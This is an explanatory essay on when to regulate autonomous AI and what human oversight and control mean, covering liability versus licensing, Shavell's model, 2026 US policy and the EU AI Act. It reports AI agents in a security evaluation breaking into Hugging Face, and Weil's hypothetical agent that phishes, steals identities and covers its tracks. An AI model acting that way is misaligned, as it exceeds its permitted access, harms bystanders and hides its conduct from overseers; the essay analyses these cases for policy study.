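# When to regulate autonomous AI systems, and what it means for humans to control them

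## The two questions: when the law acts, and who controls the running system

Autonomous AI systems carry out tasks with little or no human involvement at each step. They range from hospital software that flags suspected bleeding on a brain scan to AI agents, which plan a job, break it into parts, use other software and act on the results. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about how to regulate them. Some would leave a system alone until it does harm and then make someone pay for the damage. Others want a public body to approve the system in advance and monitor it for as long as it runs.

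People in this dispute tend to merge two questions. The first is whether a regulator or court intervenes before release, during use or after harm. The second is what people inside or near the system can do while it is running. Answering one does not settle the other. For example, a regulator can license a machine that runs too fast for anyone to correct, and a firm can keep a trained operator at the off switch in a country that has no AI law.

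### When public authority steps in

A before-the-fact ("ex ante") rule is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as a duty to test a system, document it or get approval for it. An after-the-fact ("ex post") rule imposes a consequence, typically damages or a fine, for harm or a breach. Medicine has both. According to *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the safety of a technology before physicians use it, and malpractice law determines who was at fault after a patient is harmed. The two kinds of rule can also interfere with each other. Under earlier FDA rules, approval in Class III, the category for the riskiest devices, could shield a company from some liability claims.

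Requiring approval is the strictest form of regulation before harm occurs, because a developer cannot proceed without a government licence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the American regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power as precedents, and considers three points at which an AI developer might need permission: before training a model, before releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), and before giving customers access to it through their own software. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which discusses a proposal for AI agents that obey the law, mentions disclosure, public evaluations and documented risk controls as lighter options. It also lists remedies after harm occurs, including ordinary claims for damages, civil penalties and strict liability, under which the injured party need not prove fault. The proposal's supporters expect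 a mixture of rules that apply before and after harm to work best.

The system's whole working life falls between the approval and the lawsuit. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires monitoring of high-risk systems after release and reports of serious incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) discusses these requirements alongside the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, which calls for continuous monitoring and an orderly way of retiring a system. These duties are hard to classify as acting before or after harm, because monitoring is required whether or not anyone gets hurt, while an incident report is required only once something has gone wrong.

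AI systems can also cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A law whose duties began at release would not have covered this attack. A Harvard Law School forum on how government should respond to it prompted Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026). Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a similar worry in Europe, where recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing. Europe has the AI Act, but the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim damages.

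Some people in the United States argue that liability makes regulation unnecessary. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this is a reason not to regulate them. Marcus seems right that the two are compatible, since medicine has long had both, though that leaves open how much of each a country should want. Regulation is hard to time in any case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Early rules may turn out useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive proof may leave people exposed.

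### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws on research on company boards to distinguish control from oversight, terms that lawmakers and standards bodies often use interchangeably. Control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition taken from that research. Oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. In this account, control acts directly on the system before or during operation, through limits in the code, an isolated test environment or a shutdown procedure. Oversight happens after the event, or at the level of management and policy, as when someone reviews the logs, hears an appeal against an automated decision or investigates an accident. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight is meant to detect them, repair them and give people a reason to avoid future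 ones.

Oversight and control are not cleanly separate. Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its release, as oversight, because it finds faults but leaves someone else to fix them, which is control. An alarm that reports odd behaviour to a human is also oversight, and someone still has to act on the report. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore depends on control, and an overseer with no means of acting can only record the failure. One can describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end as a machine plus an overseer, or as a single system with a person inside it. Manheim and Homewood think this choice of boundary affects how managers run the line in practice.

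They also count liability and government supervision as oversight, which would again combine the questions of timing and control. The two questions stay separate if human oversight means only that people monitor a system and step in when needed, without taking part in every decision. Human control is the power to start, limit, change or stop what the system does.

Philosophers add a more demanding notion called meaningful human control, which requires that the system respond to human reasons and that a person can fairly be held responsible for what it does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out its two conditions, which go back to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The first, "tracking", holds when the system would have behaved differently if the relevant human reasons had been different. The second, "tracing",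 requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands its capabilities and is in a position to bear moral responsibility. A system can track some reasons and miss others. For example, a self-driving car may brake, merge and yield well but still fail to respond to its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

### In the loop and on the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the term "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person is there to prevent accidents. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises grave actions, and in machine learning, people's responses are used as training material. The user of an AI agent may now be doing all three jobs.

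Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the decision process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default, but the person could prevent, change or override it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

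A scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 shows why the difference is easy to overlook. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. The two levels are adjacent, but an operator who is distracted and doesn't respond blocks the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

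One person can have different roles in controlling the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrules it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking is over before anyone could intervene, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory and count it as a third way of being on the loop, after watching in real time and reviewing past behaviour to correct future behaviour. They argue that setting a threshold in advance differs from design if the person sets it for a particular use, looks at how the system then behaves, and can revise it.

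The anticipatory role matters most for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that real-time monitoring is hard when agents work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she checks every reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she reads only a weekly summary, she may learn too late that the agent has disclosed something confidential. They suggest that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask her, and revise them as she inspects what it did.

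Holding one of these positions doesn't guarantee that a person has any effect. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and can consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. An employee who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without looking, is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. For the same reason, they argue that the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight may protect people better than the older European rule against decisions "based solely on automated processing", which rubber-stamping can satisfy on paper.

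Human control also depends on what the person sees and when. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. A request for approval that arrives after an irreversible act is only a notification. The overseer's judgement matters too, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. Baum and Laux describe a subtler problem, in which an intensive-care doctor has worked with a warning system for so long that the doctor has adopted its way of assessing risk. The doctor can still override the system, but has partly lost the independent view needed to see that it is wrong.

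### Three layers of oversight

Much of this assumes one person and one machine, but organisations seldom work that way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Its working definition treats human oversight as a deliberate activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. Oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. For oversight to be deliberate, an organisation has to give somebody the job and train them for it.

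Gaube and colleagues apply the idea to a tool that reads CT scans of the head. The tool marks suspect regions, estimates the probability of a haemorrhage and moves urgent-looking scans up the radiologist's list. A missed bleed may mean treatment comes too late, and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment. The radiologist on duty oversees the tool in real time, comparing its output with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and overriding it where they conflict.

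Systemic oversight is meant to catch faults that don't show in a single scan, such as worse performance for one group of patients or a decline after a software update. Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, perhaps weekly or monthly. They can order retraining, change the working routine or suspend the tool. In compliance oversight, compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators check the tool against its approved use and can restrict it or withdraw its certification. In the general framework, this layer monitors in real time, but in the head-scan example it relies on periodic audits and incident notices, which is surely closer to what a regulator can manage.

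The radiologist in this example is both gate and switch, because the report needs a radiologist's signature and the same person is supposed to notice when the tool is wrong. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by treating "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person may combine. Baum and Laux are warier, because someone who helps to run a process may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest placing an independent overseer at one of the outer layers. At the outermost layer the overseer may be a public authority, so the question of who controls the system overlaps with the question of when the law acts.

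### What makes a learning system different

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a thermostat to distinguish responding from learning. The thermostat's behaviour changes with the temperature, but its rule stays the same. Somebody wrote that rule, and an inspector can read it. A learning system gets its behaviour from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of a network's connections when the model makes mistakes, producing patterns that nobody coded by hand. An inspector therefore has to learn about the system largely by testing it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that no tester can list every sequence of actions a flexible system might take, so even testing has limits for agents.

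A learning system may also change after release. Its maker may retrain or update it, and a customer may train it further on local data. A language model with fixed weights will still respond differently to new instructions and examples. Even an unchanged system may perform differently because the world, the users or the data have changed. This is called drift, and it can happen when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to see different patients.

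This makes a check before release less valuable to a regulator. According to the explanation of "AI system" in the OECD's *What is AI?*, later adaptation can invalidate assurances about safety at the time of release, so a regulator would need assurances for all future versions under all possible future data. Automated tests built into the adaptation process may help to some extent. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) finds the same problem in medicine, where approval procedures suit a fixed product rather than a self-evolving agent.

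### Where the positions part

Four positions recur in the dispute. The first is that courts and regulators should act only after damage or a breach. The second, its main rival, is that a public body should approve systems in advance and supervise them throughout. The third relies mainly on a person who can understand, override and stop the system. The fourth relies on the firm's own controls, checked by internal auditors who are independent of the staff running the controls and report to the board, and by an outside auditor. A legislature can combine these positions, as the EU partly did by putting monitoring and human oversight in the same Act.

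They disagree partly about facts. One dispute is whether human overseers catch errors or miss them because of automation bias and fatigue. Another is whether control that works at release still works after retraining, updates and drift. People who agree on both points may still differ about the trigger, the event or threshold that allows or requires a regulator to intervene. It could be an injury, a near miss, a failed test, or a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused.

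## The view that the law should wait for harm

Two groups want the law to wait for harm. Free-market writers distrust regulators and want developers to have room to experiment. Some scholars of tort law, the law under which injured people sue for compensation, want AI companies to pay for damage more often than they do now. Both groups would let developers release a system without asking permission, and bring in a court or an enforcement agency after something goes wrong.

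### The case against acting early

Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, made this case in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). He argues that developers should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them in advance should have to show why. Under the rival "precautionary principle", the developer has to prove that an invention is harmless.

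Much of the argument is that regulators cannot know in advance how a new technology will be used, because people discover its uses by trial and error. A rule written beforehand is therefore partly a guess about problems that may never arise. Even when the rule looks prudent, it also stops experiments that would have turned out well, and the loss goes unnoticed because the resulting products never existed. Thierer gives the example of volunteers who make prosthetic hands on 3-D printers. The FDA regulates comparable commercial devices, but few of the volunteers ask for its permission.

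Thierer allows exceptions. Governments restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas, and precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when it is improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. These criteria work well for clear cases. They help much less with the risks of advanced AI that might be irreversible and catastrophic but whose probability and timing are in dispute. Since Thierer puts the burden of proof on those who want precaution, the default in such cases is not to impose it.

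A country without an AI statute still has laws that apply to AI. In testimony to Congress in May 2025, Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, listed civil rights law, product recalls, the law on defective products and the rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. Four federal agencies had already said that their existing powers covered automated systems, and the Massachusetts attorney general had issued similar advice about state law. Thierer therefore asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI regulation. State lawmakers had by then introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. That September, according to the R Street Institute, Thierer testified again that every state already had general laws for any real-world harm from AI.

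In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for a related policy on different grounds. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They accept that such forecasts are uncertain, so they prefer policies that would still help if theirs were wrong. They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when harm occurs.

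Resilience requires more than waiting for harm. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) include measures such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents, and using AI to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. Some of these would be duties that apply before any harm occurs, but none requires an official to decide whether a developer may release a model. They recommend strengthening defences where possible, but concede that it isn't always. No defence against nuclear weapons exists, so governments have had to rely on deterrence and on limiting who has them.

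### Liability as a substitute for agreement

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, opposes the kind of moratorium that Thierer supports, because it would remove state liability rules, probably without replacing them. But Weil thinks regulation should not be the main tool. *The case for AI liability* (2025) argues that a legislature that writes safety rules must first agree on how large the risk is and how much to spend on reducing it. Experts on AI disagree about both, so the rules may be too weak or too strict. An agency that approves products has the same difficulty, since it must decide which risks are acceptable.

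Liability doesn't require lawmakers to settle in advance whether an AI system is dangerous. A company that correctly believes its system is harmless will have nothing to pay, while a company that is wrong will pay in proportion to the damage. Weil adds that a firm has little reason to exceed a fixed standard or keep improving safety after approval, whereas it can face damages for as long as its product is in use. This incentive matters most for bystanders, such as people whose identities an AI agent has stolen, because they can't put pressure on the company by switching to a competitor as dissatisfied customers can.

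Weil uses such a case to argue that existing law has a gap. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so a careful user would neither prevent nor detect the theft. To recover anything from the developer, the victims might have to identify a specific precaution that it should have taken and that would have stopped the theft. Under Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed only that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If Weil is right, Thierer's list of existing remedies is less complete than it appears.

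The two also differ over how demanding liability should be. Under negligence, the more common rule, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil expects courts to interpret this narrowly for AI. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have used a lighter car. Similarly, a court might ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a capable system at all. For this reason, Weil prefers strict liability, whereas Thierer warns against "punishing liability" for online platforms whose users misbehave.

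### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, offered a general way to choose between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. The choice depends on four things:

- who knows more about the risk, the firm or the public authority;
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do;
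- whether its victims would actually sue;
- what each system costs to administer.

Liability works well when firms understand their own risks better than officials do, because it lets the firms choose the precautions. It is also simpler to administer, since courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must visit careful and careless firms alike. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

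The tests of payment and suit are easiest to follow with numbers. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that a firm chooses its spending on care to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

Here x is the cost of care and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care. The chance that victims sue is q, the harm is h and the firm's assets are y. The formula takes the lesser of h and y because a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

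Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $3 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm, so society gains $2 million. A company that is sure to be sued for the harm and able to pay damages will take the precaution, because it also reduces the company's expected liability by $5 million.

A company with assets of 30 million will not take the precaution. It can lose at most 30 million, so cutting the probability by five percentage points saves it only 1.5 million. A rich company with a 50% chance of escaping suit will not take the precaution either, because doing so saves it only 2.5 million. Both companies are acting sensibly from their own point of view when they leave out a precaution that is worth more than it costs.

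| Company | Its expected saving from care | Its saving if courts double damages |
|---|---|---|
| Sure to be sued, able to pay any award | 5 million | 10 million |
| Sure to be sued, assets of 30 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 50% chance of suit, able to pay any award | 2.5 million | 5 million |

Doubling damages to 200 million fixes the incentive for the company that might escape suit. Shavell's general rule is that if injurers are held liable with probability q, courts should multiply damages by 1/q. The larger award makes no difference to the company with 30 million, because it would lose everything either way. Doubling would be a mistake for a company certain to be sued, because it would then be willing to spend up to 10 million to prevent 5 million of expected harm.

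Higher damages can make up for a low chance of suit only if the company can pay them. With a 50% chance of suit, the award has to exceed 120 million before the precaution saves the company money. A company worth 100 million can't pay that much, so it would skip the precaution however high the court set the damages, even though it could compensate its victims in full.

A regulator could make all of these companies take the precaution, but would have to know that it was worth requiring. In Shavell's model, firms differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows its own potential harm, but the regulator knows only the distribution across firms and has to set one standard for all of them. The best uniform standard suits the average firm, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. Under liability, firms that could do more harm take more care, at least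 until the harm exceeds their assets. But a firm takes too little care if it might not be sued or could not pay for all the harm.

These weaknesses partly offset each other, and Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability is usually best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Liability is enough by itself if every firm is sure to be sued and can pay, and it adds nothing to regulation if suits are very unlikely or firms have very few assets. The model therefore supports waiting for harm only under fairly strict conditions.

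Whether AI meets those conditions depends on the harm. Liability should work reasonably well when a wealthy company's product injures an identifiable customer. It works badly when a small developer could cause a disaster, or when a system slightly harms many people who each have too little at stake to sue. The test of knowledge is harder to apply. Weil argues that limited government expertise strengthens the case for liability, and a developer surely knows its own model better than an official does. But developers can misjudge how dangerous their models are. In an extension of Shavell's model, firms that underestimate a risk take too little care even though they know they might have to pay, and a better-informed regulator can correct this.

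Shavell's later work also supports Weil's preference for strict liability. A firm that takes reasonable care under the negligence rule pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the risky activity. Strict liability makes the firm count those accidents as a cost when it decides whether to go ahead with the activity. Shavell extends the argument to research and development, which courts find hard to include in a standard of care.

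### American practice in 2026

The United States came close to this position in its written policy in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, created what the Federation of American Scientists describes as the first federal review framework for frontier models, the most capable AI models. Companies may submit an unreleased model to the government for assessment up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the order instructs the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which developers can ask the government to run.

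The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) considered this the most important clause, because officials in Washington had been discussing an equivalent of the FDA for AI. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took it as a sign that the administration had little interest in regulating the industry. The president may have had no choice because, as Just Security pointed out, compulsory licensing would have needed a basis in statute.

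On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which, according to the Center for American Progress, removed the public's access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), OpenAI seemed to be limiting the model to a small group of American companies at the government's request, and the voluntary programme had become licensing in practice. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right* (2026) had supported the voluntary approach on the day the order was signed but warned of this outcome. Anthropic still announced the general release of a later Fable version that November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

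Supporters of waiting have reason to dislike this outcome more than an ordinary licensing law, because a statute can set out criteria and a right of appeal. A developer facing a classified test and informal requests has little to argue against. The episode also suggests that a government without a formal power to stop a release may use whatever other powers it has.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigations fit Thierer's model better. The commission confirmed in mid-October that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The commission is using its existing authority over unfair and deceptive practices,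 which Thierer listed in 2016. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could change how it designs its models, so even this kind of enforcement can affect products that have harmed nobody.

Thierer's book sets out the commission's test for an unfair practice. The injury must be substantial, consumers must have been unable to reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The commission's policy excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms". The commission would therefore struggle to call an AI company's practice unfair because of a disaster that had not yet happened, though it might still have a deception case if the company had misled people about its safeguards.

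On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). As of early December, the suit was too recent to show whether existing law covers such conduct. It does illustrate one advantage of liability, that a claim for damage doesn't depend on whether the developer had released the system when the damage occurred.

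### Harm that nobody can undo or pay for

Damages cannot reverse a death or rerun an election. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable for irreversible harms like these, and for fast ones such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, where a remedy may come too late to matter.

Shavell's analysis provides a partial reply to the objection that some harms are irreversible. Ordinary accident insurance compensates victims more cheaply than lawsuits do, so the case for liability has to rest largely on deterrence. A company that expects to pay for a death has a reason to prevent it, even though the payment cannot bring the victim back. On this view, liability can work even when the harm is irreversible. The reply fails when the harm is more than the company could pay for, which is the situation that people who worry about catastrophic AI have in mind.

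Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to injurers who cannot pay. Shavell (2005) notes that American law already requires insurance or minimum assets in fields such as driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking. Suppose the law required the company with 30 million to buy 100 million of cover. Without the precaution, a fair premium would be 10 million, the expected harm. If the insurer can see that the company has taken the precaution, the premium drops to 5 million, so the company has reason to spend 3 million on the precaution to save 5 million on the premium.

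If the insurer cannot see what the company does, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the company is careful. The company then saves nothing by taking care, and loses even the 1.5 million incentive it had when its own assets were at stake. Compulsory insurance could therefore make AI less safe unless insurers learn to judge safety practices, which will be difficult while they have few past claims to learn from. It would also regulate developers before any harm occurs, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not lawfully operate. Insurers would therefore have much the same power as a licensing office.

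*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed a broader use of punitive damages to address losses too large for any insurer. When an AI system causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the larger risk. The company would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or kill the people who would sue. The proposal is ingenious, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, which brings back much of the disagreement that liability was supposed to avoid. It also works only if a smaller accident comes first.

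### Proof, delay and small claims

A defendant normally pays only for losses that it caused. Shavell defends this principle by arguing that if a polluting factory had to pay for every cancer in the area, including those it did not cause, useful production might become unprofitable. But under the same principle, a person harmed by AI can lose a valid claim, because they may not know whether the fault lay in the original model, another firm's modification or the user's instructions, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

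Lawmakers can respond by shifting the burden of proof, as the European Union did in its revised Product Liability Directive (2024). The directive matters more now that the Commission has withdrawn its separate proposal on AI liability. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It imposes strict liability, so a victim has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

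If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the victim shows that what is to be presumed is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also remain liable for defects that arise after sale because of software updates it controls, or because it failed to supply updates needed for safety.

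The directive would not cover every harm caused by AI. It compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not for purely financial loss. Because it compensates only individuals, a company such as Hugging Face could not bring a claim. The developer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. Courts may hear this defence often in cases about AI systems whose behaviour surprises even their makers.

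Making claims easier to prove doesn't help victims who never sue. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that under regulation developers pay first and usually pass the cost on to customers, while under liability victims bear the loss first and then have to pursue compensation. Victims may get nothing if they can't afford a lawyer, or if the harm is spread across a large group of people who each lose little. Shavell describes an extreme case in which care costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent it entirely, but the injurer takes no care because a lawsuit would cost more than the harm and so nobody sues.

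Thierer's answer is the class action, which combines many small claims into one large enough to be worth bringing. An agency or a state can also sue when no single victim would. Public enforcement still takes time. California filed its case four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a filing only begins the litigation. In the meantime, the prospect of such a suit may make other developers more careful, if they expect to be caught and to have enough money left to lose.

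## The view that systems should be approved first and supervised throughout

The case for approving systems in advance and supervising them throughout is strongest when harm spreads quickly, victims cannot see it, and the developer is best placed to prevent it. Software that sorts job applications can cause such harm.

### The case for acting before release

A flawed hiring program can harm more people than a prejudiced recruiter because it repeats its mistake at every employer that buys it, while the recruiter works for only one. Suppose 500 employers use a program that, because of a flaw, wrongly rejects one application in 100, and each employer receives 2,000 applications a year. After a year, a lawsuit filed on the first day would probably still be in court, but the program would have wrongly rejected 10,000 applications, and some applicants would have encountered it several times.

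Most of these applicants would never sue, because they wouldn't know that they had a claim. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is used in ways that affect them. A lighter rule that only made employers disclose their use of AI would help, but an applicant who learned that software had scored her CV would still see only her own result. A bias against people returning from parental leave shows up only when someone compares thousands of scores, and the software company and its customers hold those scores.

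The committee also argues that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. It thinks large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. But if an employer hires nurses using a program tested on office jobs, it creates a risk that the developer may know nothing about. The argument therefore supports duties on both companies, with the heavier ones on the developer.

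The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale add in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024) that late intervention can itself cause harm. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika after many people had begun using them, and some users suffered emotional distress when they lost access. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were justified, but they argue that once people depend on a product, a regulator harms someone whether it acts or not, and that a check before release would have avoided that choice. They also expect companies to treat small fines as a cost of doing business, much as Shavell's model predicts for a firm that will probably escape a lawsuit.

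### Licensing and drug-style approval

Malgieri and Pasquale propose a licence for high-risk AI. Selling or using such a system would be unlawful until its developer had shown that it met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. For a hiring program, correctability might mean that the company can find out why the program scored someone wrongly and fix the fault for later applicants.

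Licensing mainly changes who bears the burden of proof. A rejected applicant who sues normally has to produce evidence of discrimination, while a company applying for a licence would have to produce evidence that its program does not discriminate. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the program then stays on the market under a liability rule but off it under a licensing rule. Thierer would accept leaving it on the market because a ban might block something useful, and Malgieri and Pasquale would accept keeping it off because some injuries are too serious for money to repair.

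They concede that licensing may look unworkable when companies of all sizes already use AI. They would begin with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, for example by requiring proof of fairness and accuracy once a system affects more than a million people. Licence fees would help pay for the regulator. The threshold makes the scheme more practical, but it also allows some harm to occur before a system is checked. The hiring program described above handles a million applications in its first year, so it could make all 10,000 wrongful rejections before anyone had to prove it was fair and accurate.

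The American lawyer Andrew Tutt had earlier proposed a specialist federal agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), because he doubted that criminal law and tort law could cope with complex algorithms. The agency would sort algorithms into classes by their design, complexity and potential for harm. It could keep an algorithm off the market until trials had shown that it was safe and effective. It could also require disclosure and restrict how people used an algorithm after approval, as the FDA does with drugs. Tutt thought the agency could set standards or demand information in most cases, and require approval only for the most dangerous products.

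Drug approval is an attractive model for learning systems, whose inner workings are hard to interpret, because it demands evidence about results and so lets a regulator judge a product without fully understanding how it works. But a drug trial follows both the patients who received the drug and those who did not. Hiring software is harder to test this way, because an employer learns how well the people it hired did the job but not how the people it rejected would have done. A trial could still compare scores across groups of applicants or submit matched CVs that differ only in a name, but it could not easily show that the program picks the best candidates. A learning system may also change after approval, while a drug's formula stays the same.

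### One hiring system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires much of what a licensing agency would want to see, but most high-risk systems don't need a public body's permission. For example, a small European company might sell software that reads CVs, scores applicants and gives recruiters a ranked list. Under the Act, this company is the provider and an employer that uses the software is the deployer. The main duties described below will apply to them from December 2027.

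The company must first classify its product. The Act bans some uses of AI, places detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in the Act's third annex. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a listed use.

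Systems on the list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify, but the ranking program would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. A provider that judges its own system exempt must write down its reasons before release and enter the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons. A company that wrongly exempts its system may escape the other duties until an official looks at its entry.

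Once the company accepts that its program is high-risk, it must set up a risk management process that continues for as long as the product is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce those risks and test the program against measures it chose beforehand. For example, the program might have learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with gaps in employment. The company could remove the information about gaps, test again and warn employers about any remaining bias.

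The Act also regulates the data. The Commission's original draft required data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) objected in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that these criteria conflict with basic statistical ideas in machine learning, since nobody can tell whether a dataset is free of errors without knowing the truth it is supposed to represent. The final text requires data that are sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. That is more realistic, but it leaves the company and the authorities to argue about how good the data must be.

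A provider cannot easily test whether its program treats ethnic groups differently without knowing which applicants belong to which group, but European data protection law restricts the use of such information. The Act lets the provider use it in exceptional cases, if other data, including artificial data, would not be adequate for the test. The provider must limit access to the information and delete it after correcting the bias.

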